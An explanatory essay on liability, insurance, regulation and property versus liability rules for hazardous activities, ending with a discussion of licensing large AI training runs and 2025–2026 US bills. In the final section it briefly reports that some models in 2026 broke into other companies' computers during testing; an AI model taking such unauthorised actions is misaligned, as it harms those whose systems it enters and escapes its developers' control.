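Firms with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm would spend 70% of the premium covering the $70,000 he could never have paid. He may still buy insurance if he dislikes risk enough, and it may then make him more careful if the insurer checks his precautions, or less careful if it can't. An insurer can easily see whether a company has installed a safety device, but it is much harder to judge how well the company trains its staff. Governments can deal with the reluctance to buy insurance by making it compulsory or requiring minimum assets.

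Legislatures create some of these problems. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which capped the liability of an onshore facility at $350 million. A legal cap works like a lack of assets, even if the firm could pay much more. Time limits on lawsuits work like a firm's disappearance, because victims who fall ill too late cannot sue.

### Care that makes accidents smaller

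In the example, assets of 60 had the same effect as a 60 per cent chance of paying because the precaution changed only how often accidents happened. For this reason, economists long treated the two problems as one. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that the problems differ when care reduces the harm an accident does, as lifeboats and seat belts do.

Suppose the chance of an accident stays at 10 per cent whatever the firm does, but an alarm costing 3 would send the neighbours indoors and cut the harm from 100 to 50. The alarm reduces expected harm by 5, just as the earlier precaution did. For a rich firm with a 60 per cent chance of paying, expected damages fall from 6 to 3, which just covers the cost of the alarm.

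A firm with assets of 60 that is certain to be sued would lose all 60 in an accident without the alarm and 50 in an accident with it. At a 10 per cent chance of an accident, the alarm saves the firm only 1 on average, so it doesn't buy one. It would need assets of 80 before the saving matched the alarm's cost of 3. A firm with assets between 50 and 80 could pay for the smaller accident in full, but it would rather save the cost of the alarm and risk a larger accident that bankrupts it. A firm with less than 50 gains nothing from the alarm, because either accident would take everything it has.

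The chance of escaping suit reduces a firm's reward for care proportionally. A firm that pays for six accidents in ten still saves an average of 60 cents for every dollar of harm it prevents. If liability is capped, however, a firm saves nothing by reducing harm to a level still above the cap. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan find that, under strict liability, a capped firm that can choose how much to spend on making accidents smaller spends either the right amount or nothing. This is especially worrying for very large hazards. If a gas leak could destroy a town, building the plant further away and preparing to evacuate people might save most of the residents, but a plant that would go bankrupt in any case has no financial reason to do either.

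Negligence works better here because, if courts expect the firm to have an alarm, fitting one again removes its whole expected bill. Assets of 30 are then enough to make the alarm worthwhile. This holds even if a careless firm owes only for the extra 50 of harm that an alarm would have prevented, because a firm with assets of 30 would still lose all of them.

The two problems also need different remedies. Courts can multiply damages to make up for the chance that a firm will escape suit, but larger damages do not further deter a firm if smaller ones would already take all its assets.

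Limited assets can make a firm too careful. Victims can't collect money that the firm has already spent on precautions, so they in effect pay part of the cost. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and could cause an accident with harm of 100. A precaution costing 5.1 would cut the chance of an accident from 10 to 5 per cent. It isn't worth taking, since it reduces expected harm by only 5. But the firm takes it, because it would then have only 94.9 left to lose in an accident, and its total expected cost would be about 9.85 rather than 10. If the firm also had a 5 per cent chance of escaping suit, it would not take the precaution. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that limited assets and the chance of escaping suit can cancel out in this way, although in this example that happens only for firms with assets within about 3 of the full harm.

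### When courts make mistakes

The argument so far assumes that courts judge every case correctly. If they don't, a firm may face the wrong incentives even when it has ample assets and is certain to be sued. Schwartzstein and Shleifer study courts that can see whether a firm took a precaution but sometimes misjudge whether it needed to.

Suppose a nuclear plant would bring society benefits of 10, of which its owner would receive only 2. An accident would cause harm of 100. The chance of an accident is 5 per cent, and a safeguard costing 3 would not reduce it. The expected harm is therefore 5, and the plant would produce a net gain of 5. Under a negligence rule with perfect courts, the owner would owe nothing and would build the plant.

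Now suppose that after an accident there is an even chance the court will wrongly decide that the owner should have added the safeguard. He can add it for 3, or leave it out and expect to pay 2.5 in damages. Either would cost more than the 2 he would earn, so he doesn't build the plant, and society loses the gain of 5. A regulator could prevent this by examining the design beforehand and ruling that it is safe enough, provided the ruling protects the owner in court.

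In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, court error makes liability deter too much. Courts can still make firms take the right precautions by setting suitable penalties, but the risk of a mistaken judgment drives some useful firms away. The argument holds only if the activity is worth more to society than to the firm. It might support early approval for a valuable medicine whose manufacturer fears lawsuits, but it gives no reason to restrict an activity that firms already do too much of because outsiders bear its risks.

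Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that regulators make mistakes, as judges do, though they also consider the possibility that specialist regulators make fewer. In their theory, regulation helps only if it lowers the expected legal bills of firms with safe designs much more than those of firms with unsafe ones. A regulator who approved designs more or less at random would protect both kinds of firm. If the activity does more good than harm even when unsafe firms take no precautions, Schwartzstein and Shleifer would exempt approved firms from all liability. Otherwise, they would still make approved firms pay some damages.

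A regulator's mistake can also spread further than a court's. A regulator who misunderstands a reactor may approve every reactor of the same design before anyone has seen how it fails, while a court that misunderstands it gets one case wrong, after an accident has provided some evidence. Specialist regulators would have to be better than judges by enough to make up for this.

### Defendants who bend the courts

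A rich defendant may escape liability by hiring better lawyers than its victims, dragging out the case until they give up, or bribing and intimidating the people involved. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) calls these tactics the subversion of justice and uses them to explain why the United States turned from lawsuits to regulation between 1887 and 1917.

In the late nineteenth century, American courts dealt with most industrial harm, and Glaeser and Shleifer collect evidence that big companies often got their way. Critics of Standard Oil described how it bribed and threatened witnesses and destroyed evidence. In 1866, New York's court of appeals held that a railroad that started a fire had to pay only for the house next to the tracks, partly because no private fortune could have covered the rest. By 1900, industrial accidents killed about 35,000 people a year.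 The families of workers who died received about eight months' pay on average, and around 40 per cent received nothing.

In the model, a firm can pay a fixed amount to avoid punishment, so penalties above that amount have no effect. This limits damages in the same way as a lack of assets. In the example where a precaution costs 3, strict liability works only if the firm can be made to pay damages of at least 60, and negligence only if it can be made to pay at least 30. An inspector can use a much smaller penalty, because she is more likely to catch a missing precaution than an accident is to happen. If she catches it half the time, a fine of 6 is enough.

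Larger firms do more harm and spend more on precautions, so penalties must rise with firm size. The amount a firm must spend to defeat a judge or inspector need not rise with its size. Suppose it is 100 for every firm.

| Size of firm | Damages needed under strict liability | Damages needed under negligence | Inspector's fine needed | Rules that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 6 | All three |
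| 2 | 120 | 60 | 12 | Negligence and inspection |
| 5 | 300 | 150 | 30 | Inspection only |
| 20 | 1,200 | 600 | 120 | None |

Glaeser and Shleifer think American industry moved down a scale like this one as railroads and factories grew. Their theory fits the timing better than inability to pay does. As companies became richer, they were better able to pay damages, which should have made lawsuits more attractive and regulation less necessary, but governments came to rely more on regulation and less on lawsuits.

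Even where inspection works, it may not be worthwhile. The inspector in the model can't tell which firms need the precaution, so she makes them all take it. In the example, the precaution costs every firm 3 but saves an expected 5 only at firms that need it. Inspection therefore does more good than harm only if more than 60 per cent of the firms need the precaution.

The working paper is also inconsistent about timing. It assumes that a firm invests in influence before any accident, but compares the cost of that influence with the full penalty. A firm deciding in advance would compare it with what it expected to spend on obeying the law. For the smallest firm in the table, obeying costs 3 under either negligence or inspection, so in both cases influence would be worth buying only if it cost less than 3. Inspection would then be no harder to subvert than negligence. The argument therefore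 applies better to a company that bribes a witness or delays a trial once it is in trouble than to one that has to keep politicians on its side all year.

The historical evidence gives the theory some support but doesn't test it. Much of it comes from journalists who were campaigning against the companies they described. Families of dead workers might also have received little because the law at the time freed employers from liability if the worker or a colleague had been careless. Employers' better lawyers and friendlier judges may have helped to produce those rules, but that influence is harder to show than bribery.

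Companies can also corrupt regulators, as in the last row of the table. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that when subversion is cheap enough, a government should have no rule at all, because companies would waste money defeating it. They doubt that industry captured the new agencies from the start, since the demand for regulation came from the public and populist politicians. That is evidence about why governments created the agencies, but an agency can still come under industry influence later.

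Inspection is also hard to subvert in this model only because its fines are small. A factory owner might not bother to corrupt an inspector to avoid a fine for an unguarded machine. But a company that has spent billions on a power station has much to gain from influencing the official who decides whether it may open. Being refused a licence can cost a firm as much as a large award of damages, so the firm has just as strong a reason to interfere.

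### Oil wells in Texas

Texas provides some of the best evidence that inability to pay changes what firms do. Its oil industry includes thousands of small producers that could close down and leave the state to plug their wells. In 2001, the state passed a law requiring producers to post bonds, a form of insurance that covers environmental damage the producer can't pay for. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers set premiums based on each producer's finances and safety record, so producers that were both poor and careless faced the highest premiums.

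Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of the bond requirement by using its staggered introduction in Texas. The requirement applied to each producer when its annual operating licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, and firms couldn't change them. Boomhower could therefore compare the output of producers that already had bonds with that of similar producers that didn't yet need them, in the same month and at the same oil price.

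Many small producers left the industry. Boomhower estimates that 28.3 per cent of the smallest fifth left in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5 per cent the year before. The rate for the largest fifth barely changed, from 7.0 to 7.1 per cent. Across all firms, the rule raised the exit rate by 5 to 7 percentage points, and a comparison with Louisiana, which had no such change, gives a similar figure. The smallest four-fifths of firms also cut their output by about 5 per cent as they became bonded. Most of their production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

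The environmental results were larger. Before the rule, departing firms left about 16 wells a month with no owner to plug them, and afterwards they left about 3. The number of these "orphan" wells fell by 65 per cent relative to the number of sites the firms operated. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25 per cent overall, and the American Economic Association notes that they fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones. One would expect this difference if bankruptcy had been protecting small firms from the cost of their carelessness.

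Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69 per cent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. We can be less confident in this estimate because Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to particular firms, so he compared statewide totals before and after the law. Measured against Louisiana, the fall is 51 per cent. He also checked every other rule that the Texas oil regulator changed in 2001 and 2002, and most were procedural and unlikely to have made drilling safer.

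Bonds still haven't made Texas producers pay for every well. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive wells had no established owner because the companies responsible for them had gone bankrupt or no longer existed. At least eight had burst with brine since October 2024, costing the state millions. This doesn't contradict Boomhower, who measured how many wells departing firms abandoned in the years around the change.

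The study shows that poor firms took more care, or left, once they could rely less on bankruptcy. It doesn't show that liability would have had this effect without regulation. Texas imposed the requirement through its operating licences, before any harm had occurred, and insurers then charged firms for the risk.

The evidence also cannot show whether a bond requirement would prevent a rare disaster. Suppose each of 8,000 producers had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a catastrophe. Ten years of records would contain 0.08 catastrophes on average, so researchers could not tell whether a rule had halved the risk. Insurers would have the same problem. They can price the risk of a leaking well from thousands of past leaks, but they have no such record for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. And if a catastrophe did far more damage than the bond covered, the firm would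 still have little reason to worry about the damage beyond the bond.

### Parents and subsidiaries

A large company can make part of itself judgment-proof by putting its dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Under limited liability, the subsidiary's victims usually can't collect from the parent company. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied what happened when the US Supreme Court strengthened that protection.

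The case, *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), concerned a 1980 federal law that makes companies pay to clean up contaminated sites. Some federal appeals courts had made it easier than others to hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's cleanup costs, and the Supreme Court overruled those courts. Parent companies in their regions gained protection, while the law changed less elsewhere, so Akey and Appel could compare how pollution changed in the two groups after the ruling. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed pollution equally in both groups, such as a national recession.

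Subsidiaries whose parents gained protection increased their toxic emissions by 5 to 9 per cent relative to other subsidiaries. Akey and Appel found that they had invested less in reducing pollution but had not noticeably changed their production, so the ruling reduced their care without raising their activity. The increase came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as the theory predicts, because a parent's protection from liability matters much less when its subsidiary can pay for its own cleanup.

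This is strong evidence that liability affects how much care firms take, because the ruling changed who would pay without changing the chemical processes at the plants. The comparison assumes that pollution in the two groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. The estimate also covers only part of liability's effect, because the subsidiaries remained liable throughout, so it doesn't show how much they would have polluted if nobody had been liable.

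Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes research in which each extra layer of corporate hierarchy was associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions. Companies may add layers to escape liability for pollution, but polluting companies may also have more layers for other reasons. The Bestfoods study avoids much of this problem because the Supreme Court, rather than the companies, changed the protection from liability.

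Toxic emissions are a poor guide to rare disasters, however. Plants release emissions routinely, and managers can predict fairly well that more pollution now will mean a larger cleanup bill later. They may not plan at all for a disaster that has a tiny chance of happening in any year, whoever would have to pay for it. Making a parent company liable also helps only up to the value of the parent's assets. If a subsidiary with assets of $50 million could do $100 billion of harm, victims could collect much more from a parent worth $10 billion, but nine-tenths of the loss would still fall on other people.

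## Do property rules protect people better than liability rules?

A liability rule lets a firm act first and pay for any harm afterwards. People who doubt that the firm will pay may want the power to refuse beforehand, which a property rule gives them. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) introduced the scheme lawyers still use to compare the two.

A legal system must decide who holds a right, such as whether a town is entitled to clean air or a factory is entitled to pollute it, and how to protect that right. Under a property rule, nobody may infringe the right without the holder's prior consent, so the holder can name a price or refuse altogether. Under a liability rule, anyone may infringe it by paying damages set by a court, even if the holder would have asked for more. The same right can have both kinds of protection. A private buyer needs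 a landowner's consent, but a government can take the land and pay what officials think it is worth.

Suppose the pesticide factory releases fumes all year round, which cost each of 500 households $10,000, or $5 million in total. A filter would stop the fumes. If a property rule protects the households' right, a court will issue an injunction ordering the factory to stop, and the factory must then fit the filter or get every household's consent. If a liability rule protects the right, the factory may keep releasing the fumes as long as it pays the households $5 million.

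The law could instead give the right to the factory. Under a property rule, the households would have to pay whatever price the factory would accept to stop. Under a liability rule, they could force it to stop by paying a court's estimate of what stopping would cost it. Calabresi and Melamed noticed that earlier writers had overlooked this last rule. Judges seldom impose it, because they would have to work out how much each household gained from cleaner air and charge it accordingly. But it can be the fairest of the four. If a factory with poorly paid workers burns cheap coal beside a wealthy district, damages or an injunction might put the workers out of a job, whereas this rule makes the wealthy households pay for cleaner coal.

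Accident law fits the scheme too. Strict liability protects victims with a liability rule, and negligence does so only against careless injurers.

The law can also make a right inalienable, which means its holder may not sell it. No household could then sell the factory permission to pollute. Calabresi and Melamed give several reasons for such a rule. When a landowner sells to a polluter, the sale harms neighbours who had no part in it. If that harm is plainly more than any polluter would pay, forbidding the sale is cheaper than calculating the damages. Other harms, such as the distress people feel when somebody sells himself into slavery, have no acceptable price. People alive today might also sell off clean air that later generations will need and be unable to restore.

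### Cheap and costly bargaining

If a single landowner suffered all $5 million of the harm, it would matter less whether the landowner or the factory held the right, because they could correct a mistake by bargaining. If a filter cost $3 million, the factory would fit one under an injunction. If the factory instead had the right to pollute, the landowner would pay it between $3 million and $5 million to fit one. If a filter cost $8 million, the fumes would continue under either rule, because the factory could pay the landowner between $5 million and $8 million to lift the injunction. The rule would still affect who ends up with the money.

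Bargaining is much harder with 500 households. If the filter costs $8 million and each household can insist on an injunction, the factory would gain by paying them $12,000 each instead. But every household knows that the deal needs its consent, so it can hold out for more. If they ask for $20,000 on average, the total comes to $10 million, and the factory fits the filter, which costs $3 million more than the harm it prevents. If the filter costs $3 million and the factory has the right to pollute, each household would gain by contributing $6,000, but would gain more by letting the others pay. If enough households hold back, the factory fits no filter, and the town suffers $5 million of harm that a $3 million filter would have prevented.

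| Rule, when households can't bargain | Filter costs $3 million | Filter costs $8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Filter | Filter, wasting $3 million |
| Damages | Filter | Fumes continue |
| Factory free to pollute | Fumes continue, wasting $2 million | Fumes continue |
| Households can pay to stop it | Filter, if officials can collect the money | Fumes continue |

Damages give the right result in both cases, and only the factory needs to know what the filter costs. A court that knew the filter cost $3 million could order the factory to fit it. Calabresi and Melamed therefore recommend liability rules where bargaining is hard and nobody is sure which side can avoid the harm more cheaply. They recommend property rules where bargaining is easy.

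Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a blog post about the article, gives the version American law students learn in their first year. It adds that property rules suit rights that are hard to value in advance. If one owner wants $12,000 for a plot like those her neighbours sold for $10,000, a court can't tell whether she loves the place or is bluffing, and under a property rule it doesn't have to guess.

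The same reasoning explains why a thief can't keep a car by paying its market price. He knew whose car he wanted and could have made the owner an offer. The law punishes him by more than the car is worth to deter other people from taking cars without making an offer. But a driver doesn't know whom she might hit, so she can't negotiate with potential victims before setting off.

Scholars still disagree about which rule is better when bargaining is easy. Two people who can easily talk to each other may still fail to agree because each hides what the right is worth to him. *Optional Law in Property* describes many later articles that reject Calabresi and Melamed's preference for property rules when bargaining is easy. Several property scholars have replied that the examples those articles rely on don't come from property law. Rose similarly argues in *The shadow of 'The Cathedral'* that Calabresi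 and Melamed wrote about pollution but reasoned as if they had accidents in mind. The rule for when bargaining is difficult is less controversial, and it is the one that matters for hazards that threaten many strangers.

### A cement plant and a feedlot

New York's highest court switched from a property rule to a liability rule in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co*, with Judge Bergan (1970) writing for the majority. Dirt, smoke and vibration from a cement plant near Albany were damaging the property of seven neighbours. The company had invested more than $45 million in the plant, which employed over 300 people. The trial court had put the neighbours' permanent losses at $185,000.

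Until then, a New York landowner who proved substantial damage could get an injunction however much it cost the defendant. The court had earlier upheld an injunction against a pulp mill worth more than $1 million for polluting the stream beside a farm, and losses of as little as $100 a year were enough. That rule would have closed the cement plant. It would also have let any one of the seven neighbours demand a large share of $45 million in return for keeping it open.

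The majority granted an injunction that would end once the company paid permanent damages for past and future losses. They had considered giving the company 18 months to control the dust instead. Bergan rejected this because one company could not speed up the industry-wide research that better equipment depended on, so the deadline would only have pressed the company to buy off its neighbours.

Judge Jasen, who dissented, thought the court was "licensing a continuing wrong". He pointed out that a company that has paid once for all its future dust has no further reason to reduce it. This is a good objection to permanent damages, but not to damages paid each year for that year's dust. Jasen also observed that the dust endangered the health of the general public, and the judgment compensated only the seven neighbours who had sued. Bergan answered that public health agencies could still take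 action, and that the prospect of similar awards would encourage cement companies to look for cleaner methods. But if the plant harmed many other people, $185,000 didn't cover all the harm from its dust, and the company's decision to stay open did not prove that the plant was worth that harm.

An Arizona court used the arrangement that earlier writers had overlooked in March 1972, a month before Calabresi and Melamed's article appeared. Spur Industries kept cattle in a feedlot on farmland near Phoenix. A developer, Del Webb, built a retirement community called Sun City nearby, and the flies and smell began to hurt its sales. According to ELR's *Spur Indus., Inc. v. Del E. Webb Dev. Co* (1972), a law reporter's summary of the case, the Arizona Supreme Court closed the feedlot permanently but made the developer pay a reasonable amount towards moving it or shutting it down, because the developer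 had knowingly brought a large population into an agricultural area. According to a newspaper cutting in Del Webb Sun Cities Museum's *Feedlot move must be paid by Del Webb* (2024), Spur had done nothing wrong, since the feedlot opened in 1955, before its owners could know that a town would grow up beside it.

Calabresi and Melamed expected judges to struggle with this rule because they would have to divide the bill among many residents. The Arizona court avoided this problem because one developer had brought the residents there and could pay the whole bill, but few hazards involve a single party who can do that.

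### Courts that know only the average harm

In the filter example, the court knew that the fumes did $5 million of harm. Courts often know much less. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules*, find that for some important kinds of harmful side effect, liability rules and pollution taxes do better than property rules, including many forms of regulation, even when courts have limited information about the harm.

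A ban and a right to pollute each treat all firms alike, so lawmakers must choose between them by comparing the average benefit with the average harm. If firms instead have to pay damages equal to the average harm, each can compare that amount with its own benefit, which it knows better than a court does. Firms that gain more than the average harm keep operating, and the others stop. On average, this does at least as well as closing them all or letting them all operate.

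For example, suppose firms' benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 150. Half the firms cause harm of 50 and half cause harm of 150, but courts can't tell them apart, so they set damages at 100. Only the third of firms with benefits above 100 will operate. On average, these firms gain 125 and cause harm of 100, for a net gain of 25. Averaged over all firms, including those that close, welfare is about 8.3. It would be 0 under a ban, −25 if every firm operated freely, and about 16.7 if courts knew each firm's harm. Courts' lack of information therefore halves the gain from liability, but liability still does better than a ban.

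The result holds only if courts are right about the average harm, firms know their own benefits, and a firm's benefit is unrelated to the harm it does. Suppose instead that the third of firms with benefits above 100 each did harm of 150, and the rest each did harm of 75. The average would still be 100, but damages of 100 would leave only the most harmful firms in business, and each would do 25 more harm than good. A ban would then be better, at least until courts noticed that the firms being sued did more harm than average and raised the damages.

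Above all, firms must actually pay, which they won't always do if they are insolvent or hard to trace.

### When a ban beats imperfect liability

Let q be the probability that victims recover their losses. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every firm do harm of 100, with benefits spread evenly from 0 to 150 as before. A firm expects to pay 100q, so it operates if its benefit b is more than that. Average welfare across all firms is then

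W = (1/150) ∫ (b − 100) db, from b = 100q to b = 150

which works out as

W = (−3750 + 10000q − 5000q²) / 150

A ban that costs nothing to enforce gives welfare of 0 for any q. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for firms whose benefits are spread from 0 to 200.

| Chance that victims recover | Welfare, benefits from 0 to 150 | Welfare, benefits from 0 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.3 | 25.0 |
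| 75% | 6.3 | 23.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 18.8 |
| 25% | −10.4 | 10.9 |
| 0% | −25.0 | 0 |

In the middle column, the ban does better than liability when victims have less than a 50 per cent chance of recovering. At exactly 50 per cent, firms with benefits from 50 to 100 operate when they shouldn't, and each lowers welfare by 25 on average. An equal number of firms have benefits from 100 to 150 and raise welfare by the same average amount, so the two groups cancel out. Small failures of liability do little damage. When the chance of recovery falls from 100 to 75 per cent, welfare drops by only about 2, because the extra firms that operate have benefits just short of the harm they do. The fall from 25 per cent to 0 lowers welfare by more than 14, because the extra firms gain almost nothing from operating.

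When benefits range from 0 to 200, liability does better than the ban if victims have any chance of recovering damages. Half of these firms produce benefits greater than the harm they do. Even with no liability, their net gains make up for the net losses from the other half, and any damages improve the result by making the worst firms close.

More generally, if benefits run from 0 to M, with M between 100 and 200, the ban is better when q is less than 2 − M/100. If the most any firm gains is 120, liability is better only when victims recover more than 80 per cent of the time. If no firm gained more than 100, a ban would never do worse than liability. Weak liability therefore does not justify a ban by itself. One also has to know how many uses of the activity are worth their harm, and damages were supposed to make that information about firms unnecessary.

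Enforcement costs shift the dividing line. If a ban cost 5 per firm to enforce, liability would be the better rule in the first industry once victims had about a 37 per cent chance of recovering, although lawsuits cost money too. The calculation also ignores that firms take less care as q falls, and including the extra harm would make the ban look better.

### Paying to endanger others

These averages don't show who gains and who loses. When victims of firms in the first industry recover half the time, liability and the ban both give welfare of 0. Nobody gains or loses under the ban, but under liability the firms make an average profit of 33 after paying damages. The victims would prefer the ban, because under liability they bear an average of 33 in uncompensated losses.

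Even if victims were fully compensated, many people would object that a liability rule lets a company buy the right to endanger others. Jasen complained that the majority in Bergan's case had told the cement company it could go on harming its neighbours "so long as you pay a fee for it". The neighbours had not agreed to this, and some might have refused any offer.

Economists reply that requiring consent for every risk would stop much of ordinary life. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, drivers would have to buy the right to sever someone's arm or leg before they set out. Because society permits driving, some people will be injured without their consent, and the remaining choice is whether the injurer or the victim bears the cost. On this view, letting injurers create the danger for free shows less regard for victims than requiring them to pay damages. Friedman's *My Response to Bork and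 Landsburg* uses the distinction between property and liability rules to explain why the law treats taking somebody's car differently from imposing a cost on him and paying for it. Friedman suggests that the distinction may also justify a moral difference.

This is a good reply when most people both create the risk and face it, as on the roads, and when money can repair most of the injuries. It is less convincing when a few firms get the benefit and other people might die, because damages can't compensate the dead. Calabresi and Melamed don't apply liability rules to everything. They would punish a deliberate attack as a crime, because an attacker who chooses his victim could have asked for consent, and they note that the law sometimes forbids sales altogether in matters of bodily integrity.

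A company that knowingly exposes a whole city to a small chance of disaster falls between the attacker and the driver. It knows it is creating the danger and roughly who will face it, but it can't ask everyone for permission. For polluters in this position, Calabresi and Melamed accept a liability rule because bargaining is impractical. Someone who finds that answer unsatisfactory could propose that the state decide on everyone's behalf, instead of requiring each person's consent.

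### Licences and bans

A licence resembles a property rule in which the state gives or refuses consent for the public. It solves the problem of holdouts, because a firm needs consent from one agency instead of every household. A corrective tax resembles a liability rule, since any firm that pays may go ahead. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a tax on land sales to polluters, equal to the estimated harm to the neighbours. An absolute ban resembles inalienability, because nobody has the power to permit the activity, but a ban is in effect a licence if officials can make exceptions.

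However, a licence differs from a property rule in who decides and who is paid. A household offered $12,000 to put up with fumes would get the money but also have to breathe the fumes, so its refusal is some evidence of what clean air is worth to it. The state doesn't suffer the harm when it grants a licence, or lose the profit when it refuses one. Its officials may approve a dangerous plant to please an employer, or refuse a useful one because they would be blamed for an accident and get no credit for the benefits. A household that sells its consent keeps the payment, whereas a licensed firm pays any fee to the government, and the people exposed to the danger normally get nothing unless they can also sue.

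Bargaining can't correct an official's mistakes either when a hazard affects millions of people. If a court wrongly gives one landowner the right to stop a factory, the factory's owner can buy that right. But if an agency wrongly approves a plant that endangers millions, they can't organize to pay the firm to close it, and if the agency wrongly refuses a plant, the firm can't buy the consent of millions. Calabresi and Melamed's case for property rules assumes that bargaining is easy, so it doesn't support licences for hazards of this size, and their scheme would favour liability instead. The case for a licence has to rest on other grounds, such as that victims probably won't recover their losses, or that officials may be able to catch an unlicensed plant more easily than victims can trace an injury to its cause.

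An absolute ban needs even stronger evidence. Calabresi and Melamed argue that a ban saves the trouble of calculating damages, but that argument works only where it is already clear that almost no use is worth the harm it causes. A ban also goes further than inalienability usually does. A person who can't sell a kidney can still keep and use it, but a banned factory cannot operate even if all its neighbours would welcome it.

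A licence can do better than a ban because officials can approve only the uses whose benefits exceed their harm. In the industry with benefits from 0 to 150, officials who judged every application correctly would let only the best third of firms operate, and welfare would be 8.3, the same as under perfect liability. But officials would have to be very accurate. If they misjudged one in 20 of both the good and the bad applicants, welfare would fall to about 6.3, which is what liability achieves when victims recover three-quarters of the time. If they misjudged one in five, welfare would fall to 0, the same as under a ban, because bad applicants outnumber good ones by two to one and approving a bad one loses more on average than approving a good one gains.

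## What would a licence for large training runs control, and could it be enforced?

A licence works better than a ban only if officials can tell good applications from bad ones, and whether they can depends on what the application is for. People use "licensing AI" to mean at least four different requirements.

A developer may have to notify the government of a training run without needing anyone's approval. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify officials of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

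Approval of a run means training can't start until officials agree to it. Approval of a release means the developer can train any model but can't sell or publish it until officials have examined it. A charter is permission for the company itself to be in the business, like a bank charter.

| Requirement | What officials can examine | Can they stop training? | Can they stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
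| Notice of a run | The plan | No | No |
| Approval of a run | The plan | Yes | Only through conditions on the run |
| Approval of a release | The finished model | No | Yes |
| Charter | The company's staff, security and record | By revoking or restricting the charter | By revoking or restricting the charter |

Officials can test a finished model before approving its release, but to approve a training run they must rely on a description of a model that doesn't exist yet, and even its developer can't predict exactly what it will be able to do. Approval at release, however, comes too late to prevent earlier harm, for example if a thief copies the model or if it breaks into other companies' computers during testing, as some models did in 2026. By then the developer has also spent the money, and a refusal may destroy an investment of billions of dollars. The developer therefore has more reason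 to put pressure on officials than it would before the run, when it would lose only an opportunity.

### From a suggestion to bills

Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) set out an early and influential version of the idea in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report their work, and enforce the standards, possibly through licences to develop or deploy the most capable models. They compared this with the regulation of aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. But they thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate, and warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger warranted.

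S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, was a step towards such a licence. It covered systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a definition the Secretary of Energy could change only by a rule that Congress approved, according to Congress Docket. The Department of Energy would run an evaluation programme, and developers would have to supply details of a model's training and design. According to the text on congress.wiki, nobody could deploy a covered system without complying with the programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Deployment would not require official approval of the evaluation results.

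At the minimum rate, the fine for a year of violation is $365 million. A developer that expected to earn $5 billion from a model in that year might simply pay it as a cost of doing business. The bills of 2026 include penalties that a company can't treat this way.

### The Ban Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) calls it the Ban Superintelligence Act, identifies it as House bill H.R. 10538, and names Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among its promoters.

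The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on "advanced" AI, and then allow advanced AI only with the permission of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. The sponsors' section-by-section summary defines advanced systems as those trained with 10²⁵ operations or more (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter.

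Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The bill therefore combines notice, approval of releases and a charter. A separate power to refuse each run may matter little in practice, since a company that depends on the department for its charter would be unlikely to start a run after the department objected to the plan.

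Wilkins reports that the department could adjust the definition of advanced AI as the technology changed, and that companies would have to give it complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, or be barred from working in the industry for ten years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that dissolves the company and permanently ends its business.

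The threat of prison still works when a company could not pay damages. However, a company would fight penalties this severe, and prosecutors may hesitate to seek them for a training run that slightly exceeded the limit.

The ban on superintelligence would be harder to apply than the rule for advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued before the full text, covered systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. According to Stan, the bill as introduced covers systems that outperform humans in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. To enforce either version, someone must determine what a model can do, and experts may disagree about that even after months of testing. A developer also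 can't know before a run whether the result will be legal.

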